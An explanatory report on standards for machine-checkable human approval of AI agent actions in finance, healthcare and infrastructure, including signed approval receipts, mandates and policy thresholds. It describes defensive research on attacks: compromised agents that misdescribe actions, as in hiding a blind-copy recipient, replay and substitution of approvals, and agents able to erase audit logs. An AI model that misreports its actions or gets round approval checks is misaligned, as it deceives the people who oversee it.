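# Standards for machine-readable human authorization of high-consequence AI actions in finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure

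## What does it mean for a machine to check a human's authorization?

Machine-readable human authorization is a record, in a format that software can check, showing that an identified person with the right authority approved an action before a computer system carried it out. The subject has become more urgent because AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, can now release payments, prepare prescriptions and send commands to industrial equipment. Organisations have long asked people to sign off on such steps, but there is less agreement on how the system that executes a step, such as a bank's payment engine, a pharmacy system or a breaker controller, can confirm that a person approved that exact step and identify who it was.

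*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a company's treasury that proposes to wire $2.4 million to a new beneficiary. Under the company's policy for wires above $100,000, this transfer needs two approvers, one of whom is the controller, Jordan Chen. The request lapses if the approvals do not arrive within fifteen minutes.

### Login, access and approval

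The system must make three checks before it sends the proposed wire transfer. Authentication establishes who is making the request, access control determines what that party may generally do, and action-level approval determines whether this specific transfer, for this amount and to this account, may proceed.

The agent easily authenticates itself by presenting a cryptographic credential, much as an employee logs in with a password, and the payment engine recognizes it as the treasury's agent. Olivier, writing for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, observes that the field has spent years standardizing how parties prove who they are, and argues that it now needs to apply the same rigor to what they may do once identified.

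Software usually gets access by presenting a token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines the scheme that many web services use to grant limited access without sharing passwords. An authorization server, the service that decides on access requests, issues the software an access token, a string that represents a range of permitted operations (the scope) and a lifetime. In Hardt's example, a printing service gets a token for a customer's stored photos without receiving the customer's password. The treasury agent's token might have the scope "initiate payments" and a lifetime of an hour.

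When the wire request arrives, the payment engine can check that the right server issued the token, that the token has not expired and that its scope includes payments. The 2.4 million dollar wire passes these checks, but so would a routine 900 dollar payment to the firm's stationer, or a wire to a thief whose forged invoice the agent had mistaken for a real one. In the last case the agent is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a component tricked into misusing its genuine authority.

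Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026) describe the same limit in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, observing that in many deployments the system receiving a request cannot determine from the token alone whether the operation is acceptable. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, add that a token typically works for many transactions and so grants more access than any one of them needs. An attacker who finds a token in a log file or a crash dump can use it to start a new transaction with a larger amount. Extensions to OAuth can restrict a token to a single transaction, but the basic framework does not require them.

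### What the approver signs

Chen can approve one wire and nothing else by signing its hash, a short fingerprint that anyone with the original data can recompute. SHA-256, the function Schrock specifies, always produces a 256-bit hash, and changing the amount by one cent produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second wire instruction with the same hash. Both sides must write out the details in exactly the same form, because the same facts in a different order would produce a different hash.

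A digital signature ties that hash to a key. Chen's phone or security key holds a private key and uses it to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that this private key made the signature and that the signed data have not changed since. When the company enrols the key, it vouches that the key belongs to Jordan Chen. The signature cannot prove this, so the check is only as reliable as the enrolment.

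A signed approval can also be copied. If it could be reused, somebody could present it twice and send 4.8 million dollars. The signed data therefore include a nonce, a single-use random number, and the executing system keeps a list of the approvals it has already acted on and refuses repeats. Schrock asks for at least 128 random bits, enough that two requests will not share a number by chance. However, two payment engines that keep separate lists could each accept the same approval once.

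The two-approver rule is a form of dual control, which requires two different people to act before an operation can take effect. Banks used dual control long before AI agents existed. In Schrock's format, software checks that the two approvers have different identifiers and that neither is the agent that proposed the wire. Whether the identifiers belong to two people again depends on enrolment. If the company has registered Chen twice under different names, the software cannot detect this from the signatures alone.

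### The gaps that new formats claim to close

Schrock argues that present practice leaves three gaps. One is that approval covers sessions and scopes, while the harm comes from single actions. The standard example is business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal impersonates a supplier or an executive and gets a company to change the account it pays. The change goes through a valid session and an approved channel, so controls that check only the session don't detect the fraud.

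This is the best supported of the three claims, since Rosomakho and colleagues reach it independently from the executing system's side. Signing the exact action only partly protects against the fraud, though. If Chen believes the forged email too, Chen will sign the hash of the fraudulent wire, and every check will pass. The signature does prevent the system from releasing a different wire from the one Chen approved.

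The record of an approval may also be unreliable. Schrock writes that when a company does ask for approval, the approval is typically a click in a workflow tool, stored in a database that the tool's operator can edit. A dishonest administrator could insert a click that Chen never made, or delete one. A signature from a key that only Chen holds removes that power. But if the operator keeps the key and signs for Chen after a login, the signature is only as trustworthy as the operator. The same is true if the operator alone controls the list of enrolled keys, because it could enrol its own key under Chen's name.

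Rosomakho and colleagues point to a related weakness in agent software. The software often shows its user a confirmation box before a sensitive step, but the system that executes the step, such as a bank's, may never receive the answer. Even if the user pressed "yes", the bank has nothing it can validate.

The remaining gap is verification by outsiders. An auditor, the receiving bank or a regulator may need to establish who approved the wire, perhaps years later, when the approval service has shut down or the companies involved are in dispute. If the approval is only a database entry, they depend on whoever runs the database. Schrock proposes a record that they can check offline, using the record itself, public keys obtained from a trusted source and a published checkpoint of a tamper-evident log. Schrock acknowledges that this check cannot show whether the company has since revoked Chen's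 key or whether an unconnected system has accepted the same approval.

Schrock has a stake in this diagnosis because he or she works at EMILIA Protocol, Inc., which shares its name with the proposed format. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put much the same questions to the public in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to tie an agent's actions back to human authorization in a way that nobody can later deny, and how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and verifiable. NIST was then still choosing the scope of a demonstration project, so it treated these as open problems and endorsed no format.

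### One action or a mandate

Chen could instead have signed a mandate, a set of limits within which the agent may act without asking again. Nelson (2026) proposes one form of mandate in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*. Before the agent starts, the user signs the boundaries of what it may do, a time window, and a hash of the instructions that the agent's operator has given it. A treasury mandate might allow payments of up to 100,000 dollars to suppliers already on file. The 2.4 million dollar wire would exceed that amount and pay a beneficiary not on file, so it would be sent to Chen and a second approver for authorization.

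Mandates make agents useful, and they spare approvers the stream of requests that causes approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading. But no person has looked at the individual payments. A mandate shows that Chen accepted a class of payments, so it also permits any fraudulent payment that fits within that class.

Mandates are also harder for the executing system to check. To check the approval of a single wire, the system only has to match the wire in the queue to the one Chen signed. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may place orders of up to 2,000 dollars each but no more than 50,000 dollars in a week. After twenty-five orders at the limit in one week, any further order that week breaks the mandate, however small it is. Whoever checks the order can't tell this from the order alone. They need a running total, which has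 to cover every supplier the agent buys from. Madhira finds that existing frameworks generally lack a common way to express and evaluate such limits across organisations.

The two kinds of record are easy to confuse because both are signed and often called "receipts". *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026) lists several such records, including delegation receipts, permits showing that a policy allowed an action, and receipts for a named person's approval of a specific action. An auditor who asks whether anyone approved the $2.4 million wire needs an approval receipt, because a delegation receipt would show only that the agent had some authority to act.

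### Evidence and decision

Suppose Chen and a second approver both sign, and a minute later the bank's fraud team freezes the beneficiary's account. The transfer should not go through, even though the approval is genuine, unexpired and matches the wire to the cent.

For this reason, the main proposals separate the approval from the decision to allow the action. "A receipt is evidence, not authorization," Schrock writes. In that design, the checking software reports that the evidence satisfies the requirement, that it definitely fails, or that the software cannot tell because something it needs, such as the current policy or the status of a key, is unavailable. Even when the evidence satisfies the requirement, the authorization server still decides whether to allow the action under the rules in force at that moment. A valid receipt also does not prove that Chen understood the wire transfer,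 that the transfer was lawful, or that the bank ever sent it.

Kasselman and colleagues apply the same separation to the confirmation box in agent software. A click there does not count as authorization until the authorization server issues a grant that reflects it. The *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a sequence that starts with a denial. The component that makes policy decisions denies the request but marks it as one that could be permitted with approval. The denial stands while a person considers the request, and after the approval the same component evaluates the request again.

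The designs differ in what the executing system receives. Under the proposal by Rosomakho and colleagues, the bank receives a new access token describing the approved payment and relies on the authorization server to have obtained the approval. Schrock's record contains the approvers' own signatures, which the bank can check directly. Most firms that use OAuth already check tokens, so the token is easier to adopt. The signatures are worth the extra effort mainly where the bank has reason to doubt the server or expects to have to prove the approval to someone else.

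### What force a document has

Rules and formats for approval come from documents of very unequal standing.

| Document | Who issues it | What force it has |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature, or an agency with power to make binding rules | Binds everyone it covers, with penalties or liability for a breach |
| Regulator's guidance | A supervisory authority | Usually creates no new legal duty, but supervisors judge firms against it |
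| Adopted technical standard | A standards body, after public review | Voluntary, unless a law, a contract or a network's rules require it |
| Working-group draft | A group within a standards body | None yet; the group has taken on the work and may change any part of it |
| Individual draft | Anyone who submits one | None |
| Company specification | A single company | Binds those who accept it by contract or build on the company's product |

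OAuth 2.0 is an adopted standard. It went through public review at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards, and represents its community's consensus. The OpenID Foundation has its own procedure. Its *Public Review Period for Proposed Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification* (2025) set 60 days for public comment, followed by a 14-day member vote.

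Working-group drafts can stay drafts for a long time. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a successor to OAuth 2.0, was still a draft in October 2026, at revision 17, and will replace the 2012 text only if the IETF approves it. Adoption by a working group also doesn't imply that a text is mature. Farrel (2014) notes in *Handling of Internet-Drafts by IETF Working Groups* that the starting point may be a document already in wide use or a blank sheet. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group approved McGuinness's approval profile as an official working-group draft in June 2026 (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

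Below that are individual drafts, which anyone can write. They include those by Schrock, Nelson, and Rosomakho and colleagues. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, they have no formal status and express only their authors' opinions, and each version expires after at most six months. Working groups adopt some of them. The group on workload identity adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by September 2026 a working-group text had replaced it, but that text is not a standard either.

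Two features of these drafts can mislead a newcomer. Many are labeled "Standards Track", which on an individual draft records the status its author hopes for. They also contain many requirements marked "MUST" or "MUST NOT", which bind only a developer who chooses to claim conformance.

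## Which actions should wait for a person's approval?

Formats such as Schrock's can show that a named person approved an action, but each organisation has to set its own policy on which actions need approval. Jordan Chen's company set its threshold at $100,000. That may suit a treasury, but a hospital with a monetary threshold would not require approval for a fatal dose of a cheap drug.

### The criteria

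Most answers use some mix of six criteria: whether anyone can undo the action, how large it is, how uncertain the facts are, whether the action is new, whether the agent has the authority to take it, and whether it affects a person's rights or safety.

Irreversibility matters most, because a later review can't help if nobody can undo the action. It is a matter of degree. A company can cancel a payment that is still in its own queue, but once a thief has moved the money on, the company can only ask other banks for help. A policy also has to add up the size of related actions, measured by the money at stake or the number of people affected. Otherwise an agent could send thirty small payments without approval when a single large one would have needed it.

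Uncertainty is harder to use because an agent may not know that it is mistaken. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments. Novelty is easier to test because software can look up whether the company has ever paid this account, or whether the patient has taken this drug before, without relying on the agent's opinion.

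An action outside an agent's authority should wait for approval, whatever its size. If an agent may pay only suppliers, a ten-dollar payment to an employee needs approval from someone entitled to give it. Effects on rights or safety are a separate reason to require approval, because they include harms that are hard to measure in money, such as wrongly refusing someone a loan or doubling a dose.

An approval rule based on a single criterion usually covers too many actions or too few. A rule based on irreversibility would cover every email to a customer, though most are harmless, and a rule based on size would cover a routine monthly payroll run. Policies therefore tend to work better when they combine criteria, such as requiring approval for a large payment to a new beneficiary.

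### What the cyber agencies reserve for people

The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber security centres. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026.

The agencies advise organisations to block agents' high-impact actions, such as resetting systems, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records, until a person approves them. They single out requests to delete logs or audit records, which should be quarantined until a person has reviewed and approved them. Without that review, an agent could erase the records needed to investigate what it did.

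To decide which other actions need approval, organisations should classify each one by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before the action goes ahead. High-stakes actions must also have a person's approval.

System designers or operators should make these choices in advance and never leave them to the agent. In the treasury example, an agent that has mistaken a forged invoice for a real one will probably also misjudge the risk of paying it.

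However, the advice sets no thresholds, so one bank could treat $10,000 as high impact and another $10 million, and both could say they had followed it. The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A firm that followed this recommendation would not yet let an agent even prepare a $2.4 million wire, and its approval points would serve mainly to stop agents from moving beyond low-risk tasks into more dangerous ones.

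In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and encouraged organisations to start with lower-risk uses and expand agents' autonomy gradually. In August, after an incident that it linked to misaligned goals, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to have a person review, approve and monitor what their agents do. None of this advice is binding.

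### Twelve actions compared

The agencies leave the classification to each organisation. The table shows one way it could come out.

| Domain | Action | Criteria it meets | Can approval come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Wire $2.4 million to a new beneficiary | Irreversible, large, new | Yes; a delay of minutes or hours rarely matters |
| Finance | Change a supplier's bank details | New; redirects every later payment | Yes, ideally after a call to a number already on file |
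| Finance | Refuse a personal loan | Affects a person's access to credit | Yes, but a large lender would need many reviewers |
| Finance | Place an order in high-speed trading | Irreversible once the trade completes; large in total | No |
| Healthcare | Issue a patient's first opioid prescription | Safety, new | Yes |
| Healthcare | Renew a long-term medicine at the same dose | Safety, but familiar | Yes, though a mandate may be enough |
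| Healthcare | Send a patient's record to an outside organisation | Irreversible, affects privacy | Usually; emergencies need an override and a later review |
| Healthcare | Adjust insulin through an automated pump | Safety | No; the pump adjusts every few minutes, even during sleep |
| Infrastructure | Open a breaker for planned maintenance | Safety, many customers | Yes; operators schedule this work |
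| Infrastructure | Raise a water plant's chemical dose above its normal range | Safety, new | Yes |
| Infrastructure | Trip a breaker when a relay detects a fault | Safety, many customers | No |
| Infrastructure | Correct grid frequency after a power station fails | Safety, many customers | No |

### Actions too fast to approve

A protective relay monitors the current and voltage on a power line and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a short circuit. On high-voltage networks, detecting the fault and opening the breaker typically takes about a tenth of a second or less. Nobody could read an alert in that time, and waiting for approval would let the fault damage equipment or spread to the rest of the network.

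Grid frequency control allows slightly more time, but still not enough for a person to approve each action. The frequency, normally 50 or 60 cycles a second depending on the country, starts to fall as soon as a large power station drops out. Controllers on generators and batteries raise output automatically within seconds. If the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect whole blocks of customers to protect the rest of the system. No one approves these disconnections at the moment they happen, even though cutting off a town's electricity is a high-consequence action.

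High-speed trading programs send orders within thousandths or even millionths of a second, and the price they respond to would be gone before a person had read it.

In all these cases people approve the settings in advance. An engineer approves the current at which the relay trips, a clinician sets the insulin pump's targets, and a trading firm's risk managers set the largest order and the largest loss that its software will allow. Changing one of these settings has large consequences but is not urgent, so an AI agent that proposes a change can wait for approval. It makes more sense for a firm to require approval before an agent raises the trading limit than before each individual trade.

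Automatic stops add a second safeguard. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of the Bank's advisory group on AI thought predefined circuit breakers might be appropriate for some higher-risk uses. But an automatic stop helps only if stopping is safe. A trading program can stop sending orders, although the firm may be left holding positions it doesn't want. A frequency controller that stops during a power shortage makes the shortage worse.

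Limits set firm by firm also miss dangers that arise between firms, which could occur even if every agent stayed within its own firm's limits. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that autonomous AI could amplify market volatility, after examining how markets might react when many agents respond to similar information.

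Reviewing an action afterwards can't reverse a relay trip or a trade. Engineers use a relay's event records to check whether it tripped correctly, then adjust its settings for the next fault.

Speed justifies skipping approval only when the process requires a response faster than a person can give. A short circuit must be cut off before anyone could approve the action, but there is usually time to approve a supplier's invoice. If a company says its agent prepares large payments too quickly for people to approve, that speed is the company's own choice and doesn't justify skipping approval.

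### What agents do now

AI agents in British finance mostly advise people, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 196 respondents, 105 completed the full version, which included the detailed questions on agents.

Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Firms could report several levels of autonomy, and decision support was the most common, at 80%. Agents that act within predefined rules were reported by 46%, and agents that need human approval for certain actions by 22%. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

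Acting within rules is thus about twice as common as stopping for approval. But most of these agents help with office work or coding, and they seldom handle customers' money. No more than 9% of firms were using agents, or planned to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not let AI decide trades on its own.

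The survey describes the firms that took part, not the whole sector, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes. It also counts each firm once, whatever its size. Ten respondents accounted for 43% of the AI systems reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), so a small percentage of firms could still be running many agents.

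By contrast, a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The gap may come largely from how the surveys define "autonomy". If the term includes acting within preset rules, the British figure would also be far above 2%.

Anthropic's researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual requests through which an agent uses software, from customers of its public programming interface. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement.

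If the 0.8% held for an agent that makes a thousand tool calls a day, a person who approved only the irreversible ones would see eight requests. That would be manageable, but a bank or hospital can't assume the same rate, because nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually test and undo changes. The 0.8% also doesn't measure how many actions are dangerous, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer.

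The labels are also uncertain. Claude assigned them, and Anthropic's manual check found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share may be below 73%. The researchers could not tell whether financial trades in the sample were real or simulated. They also looked at each call separately, so they could not detect when a series of harmless-looking steps added up to something serious. The data date from late 2025 and early 2026, when agents were less capable than they are now.

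### Approve each high-consequence action

The allied cyber agencies tell organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency, at least until security practices and standards mature. Schrock's format supports the same approach. Singapore's framework for agentic AI also recommends human approval at important checkpoints.

The agencies want approval only for high-impact actions, and nobody in their camp proposes requiring it for every action. Anthropic argues, fairly, that such a broad requirement would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. If high-impact actions are as rare as Anthropic's figures suggest, requiring approval for those alone should create only modest friction.

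Requiring a person's approval slows actions down. A company needs an approver on call at night and at weekends, or its urgent payments will wait until someone is back at work. Approval also works as a safeguard only if the approver notices when something is wrong. And if an agent causes harm through many small steps, each step may be too small to require approval.

### Approve a mandate and stop at its edge

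Nelson's draft takes this approach for agents in general, and payment networks have developed mandates for purchases.

Some financial firms reason in a similar way, although they don't mention signed mandates. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants said that the rise of agents challenged the "human in the loop" approach, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around AI outputs.

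Anthropic is also closer to this position than to the first, because it wants people to be able to watch an agent and step in. Its evidence is how the behaviour of Claude Code users changes with experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users go from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to around 9%. Separate coding data from Anthropic show a similar pattern, with people making about 70% of planning decisions but only 20% of execution decisions.

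Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active supervision. It acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. By contrast, a treasurer can't prevent a wire transfer by interrupting the agent after it has sent the money.

Under a mandate, a person no longer reviews each action within the limits. Chen's treasury mandate would allow twenty-four payments at its $100,000 limit, for a total of $2.4 million, although a single wire for that amount needed two approvers. A cap on the weekly total would prevent this, but it would bring back Madhira's problem of keeping a running total.

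### Leave the choice to the accountable firm

The October 2026 guidance on good and poor practice from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) created no new expectations and left firms to judge what is appropriate and proportionate for their own use of AI, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The next month the FCA published a page on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when a supplier built the system, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent at all.

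The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) includes human oversight and escalation triggers among the FCA's expectations. Each firm decides which actions trigger a referral to a person. The argument for letting firms decide is that a small insurer's chatbot and a global bank's payment agent need different controls, and that a manager who is personally accountable has good reason to choose them carefully.

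When each firm decides which actions need approval, some of the burden falls on others. A bank that receives an instruction from another company's agent can't assume that anyone approved it, because the two companies may require approval for different actions. Accountability also works mostly after harm has occurred, and it depends on firms knowing what their agents do. In the Bank and FCA survey, 94% of the firms that completed the full version had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems.

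Officials disagree about how long existing rules will be enough. In a November speech on agents, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, stressed governance, transparency and accountability under current rules and did not call for new regulation, Legal 500 reports. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has said that agents in trading and payments could require changes to regulation, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. The FCA plans to work with other regulators, industry and AI developers on a framework that would cover agents' identity and the authority people delegate to them.

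## What must an approval record contain?

When a policy requires a person to approve an action, the executing system must receive that person's answer in a form that software can check. Schrock's draft defines such a record field by field, using Jordan Chen's $2.4 million wire transfer as its example. Companies choose their own time limits and numbers of approvers, so the example's fifteen-minute limit and two approvals are not rules of the format.

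### Describing the wire

The record starts with an action object, a short structured text that describes one operation. For the wire, it lists the action type, the target system, the wire's number in that system, the amount, the currency, the beneficiary's account, the agent that proposed the payment, the applicable policy and the time of the request.

Each entry rules out a different mistake. Without the action type, Chen's approval to release the wire could pass as approval to amend it. The wire number distinguishes this payment from another for the same amount to the same account. The currency stops anyone from paying 2.4 million pounds on an approval for dollars, and the account entry prevents a payment of the right amount to the wrong party. The agent's name lets the payment engine confirm that the agent is not also an approver. The policy entry shows which rules apply, and the time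 distinguishes this request from earlier ones.

Companies can keep the account number out of the record by replacing it with a hash of the number mixed with random data. The payment engine, which has the number and the random data, can recompute the hash. If the hash covered only the account number, anyone holding the record could hash every possible account number until one matched.

The draft uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme to write the object in a fixed form before hashing it. This published set of rules for JSON, a common text format for structured data, puts the entries in a set order and removes optional spacing. The action hash is the SHA-256 hash of the result.

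Small differences in this step can make a genuine approval useless. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested a Microsoft approval protocol that writes decimal numbers the way the Python programming language does. Three of the five sample numbers would have produced a different hash in software written in another language. This failure is safe because the system refuses the approval.

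Schrock avoids the problem by banning decimal numbers and writing the amount as text, "2400000.00". The parties still have to agree on the format, since "2400000.0" would produce a different hash. The draft also rejects any object that contains the same field twice. If an object had two amounts, one program might read the first and another the second, so Chen could approve one figure while the bank paid the other.

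### What each approver signs

Chen signs an authorization context, which combines the action hash with the conditions of the approval. Software builds a separate context for each approver.

| Entry | Value for the wire | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action hash | Hash of the action object | Approval of this wire releases a different one |
| Policy name and hash | Version 12 of the rule for wires over $100,000 | Approval under one version of the rules counts under another |
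| Initiator | The treasury's agent | The agent approves its own wire |
| Audience | The payment engine's address | A record meant for one system works at another |
| Approver and position | Chen, first | One person fills both places |
| Required approvals | Two | One signature passes as enough |
| Attempt number | At least 128 random bits, the same for both approvers | Someone combines signatures from separate attempts |
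| Nonce | At least 128 random bits, different for each approver | Someone presents an old signature as a new one |
| Issue and expiry times | 17:21:05 to 17:36:05 | Someone uses the approval after circumstances have changed |
| Display hash (optional) | Hash of the evidence of what the screen displayed | The screen showed something other than the signed action |
| Previous receipt hash | Hash of the latest entry in the log | Someone removes or reorders log entries unnoticed |

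The attempt number prevents signatures on different requests for the same action from being combined. Suppose Chen approves the wire, the company cancels that request five minutes later, and the second approver then signs a new request for the same wire. Both signatures are genuine, unexpired and cover the same action, so the other entries would not show that the two people approved different requests. The payment engine, or another component it trusts, must choose the attempt number, because the software that collects the signatures could otherwise give both requests the same one.

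Chen signs the hash of the context with a passkey, a key that stays on a phone or security key. When someone logs in to a website with a passkey, the device signs a random challenge from the site. Here the challenge is the context hash. The device must also report that it checked a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. If Chen refuses the wire, the device signs the refusal, so an auditor can tell it apart from a request that nobody answered.

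The format is still changing. The summary of revision 10 listed an audience entry, but the example record lacked one until revision 11, in August 2026.

### If the amount changes after signing

Suppose an attacker changes the amount to $2.9 million after Chen has signed. The payment engine recomputes the action hash and refuses the wire because the hash no longer matches the one in Chen's context. If the attacker also puts the new hash into the context, the context's own hash changes, and the attacker can't produce a signature that matches it without Chen's key.

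Such a change can happen without an attack. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an order for machinery with a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. The scan still identifies the employee, but the employee approved the earlier order, so the agent needs a new approval.

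These protections work only if the payment engine executes the action in the record. If the engine checks the record but then takes the amount from the agent's latest message, the check gives no protection. Kodathala and colleagues found this kind of weakness in widely used software for building agents. In four of the eight approval mechanisms they could test for it, someone could change the action after it was approved. In two products, LangGraph and Agno, anyone able to resume the paused task could substitute a different action. By the researchers' reading, none of the ten products in the audit produces a signed approval that an outsider could verify.

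### The executing system's checks

Before it sends the wire, the payment engine receives a bundle containing the action object, the contexts, the signatures, proof of the approvers' keys and any evidence of what the screens displayed. Schrock prescribes eleven checks in this order:

1. Confirm that the bundle has exactly the expected parts.
2. Recompute the action hash from the action object.
3. Recompute the hash of each context, and confirm that all the contexts name the same action, policy version, audience and attempt number.
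4. Confirm that the attempt number matches the one registered for this request.
5. Verify each signature with a key from a trusted directory, and confirm that the key was valid at the time.
6. Work out from the current policy who may approve, and confirm that the contexts name exactly those people, that enough different people signed and that the agent is not among them.
7. Confirm that the current time falls before the expiry time and after the issue time.
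8. Confirm that the audience is the payment engine's own address.
9. Obtain any other current information that the policy demands, such as whether the company has revoked a key.
10. If the contexts refer to another authorization, such as an OAuth grant, verify it separately and confirm that it covers the same action.
11. Apply the current policy again, and confirm that its version matches the one the approvers signed.

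Several of these checks compare the bundle with information that the payment engine obtained itself. Without this comparison, a dishonest sender could name two friendly approvers, collect their genuine signatures and deliver an internally consistent bundle. Under the last check, an approval that Chen signed at 17:24 no longer counts if the company changes its policy at 17:30.

The protection also depends on where the checks run. It is strongest when the payment engine performs them. A company can also run them in separate software between the agent and the engine. This stops a mistaken or manipulated agent, but anyone who controls that software can bypass the checks. Protection is weakest when nothing blocks the agent and the records are used only for audits.

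The format has had limited testing. One reference program implements the eleven checks, and its 27 test cases come from the same project. An outside developer's program passed 164 tests in July 2026, but the draft did not yet contain these checks. Computer-checked models show that the rules prevent replay and self-approval, but those models leave out the passkey step, the directory of approvers and the log.

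### Using an approval only once

Every instance of the payment engine must share one store of used approvals, and must check the store and mark the approval as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of the bundle arrive at the same moment, both checks could find the approval unused and both wires would go out.

If the connection to the bank drops just after the engine sends the wire, the engine cannot determine whether the bank received it, and sending it again could pay the beneficiary twice. Schrock requires developers to test this case. The software must report the outcome as unknown and must not blindly retry.

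An auditor cannot repeat the one-time check offline. After the engine uses the approval, the approval service creates a longer record, the trust receipt, which adds the time of use and proof of an entry in a tamper-evident log. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in the same way until a single hash covers every entry. To confirm that the receipt is in the example log of 90,210 entries, an auditor needs at most 17 intermediate hashes and the log operator's signature on the final hash.

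That confirms only that one store recorded the approval as used. A dishonest log operator could also show different versions of the log to different people, and auditors would discover this only by comparing their copies.

### What the approver saw

*Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal for checking authority in transactions by people, organisations and agents, holds that the approver approves a hash and not a screen. The signature does cover the hash, but Chen can read only the screen. If the screen shows a $240,000 payment to a familiar supplier while the hash covers a $2.4 million payment to a thief, Chen's signature is genuine and the wire goes out. Schrock calls this the gravest risk in the protocol. A passkey does not remove the risk because, as Kodathala and colleagues point out, the device signs the challenge without displaying it.

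Schrock requires the signing app to build its display from the same action object that it hashes, never from a separate description. Because the signature alone cannot show that the app did this, the draft adds an optional check called display binding, in which the app produces evidence of what it displayed. The context includes the hash of that evidence as the display hash, so Chen's signature covers it.

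One way for the payment engine to check this evidence is to generate the expected display from the action object, confirm that the hashes match and verify a signature from an app key it already trusts. The engine rejects evidence that is missing, does not match the action or comes from a source it has no reason to trust.

A match shows that trusted software tied a particular display text to the exact action. Malware on the phone could still have drawn something else over that text, and Chen may not have read the text at all. For high-value actions, the company must also register the display layout as part of the policy, so that the policy hash covers it. Above a threshold the company sets, the amount and beneficiary must also appear on a second screen whose content the approval service does not control.

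### Designs for showing the true action

Kodathala and colleagues built a working gateway, Agent Step-Up, around the same idea. It runs on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach. When the agent asks for an action, the gateway builds an approval card from the request itself and shows it on the user's phone. The user's passkey signs a hash that covers the action, and the gateway executes its own stored copy of the request. The gateway refuses the action if the agent returns with different details.

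In one test, a user asked the agent to email a report to a boss. The compromised agent added a blind copy to an outside address and left that out of its description. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All of them approved the action when they saw the agent's description, and all refused it when they saw the card, which listed both recipients.

The researchers also ran 27,108 scripted trials with simulated approvers. Where the approval did not name the exact action, a compromised agent succeeded every time in substituting another action, replaying the approval or extending a standing permission to a new recipient. None of these attacks worked against the gateway when the simulated approver read the card's main details. The gateway also lets users tick "allow similar" to create a standing permission. When the simulated approver approved 30% of requests without reading them, this option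 raised the success rate of one attack from 30% to 70%.

Another 609 test cases came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. When the agent's description of its action was false, the attack succeeded 54% of the time against simulated approvers who saw only that description, and 3% against those who saw the card. The simulated approvers compared every detail of the card with the task, which no person would do reliably.

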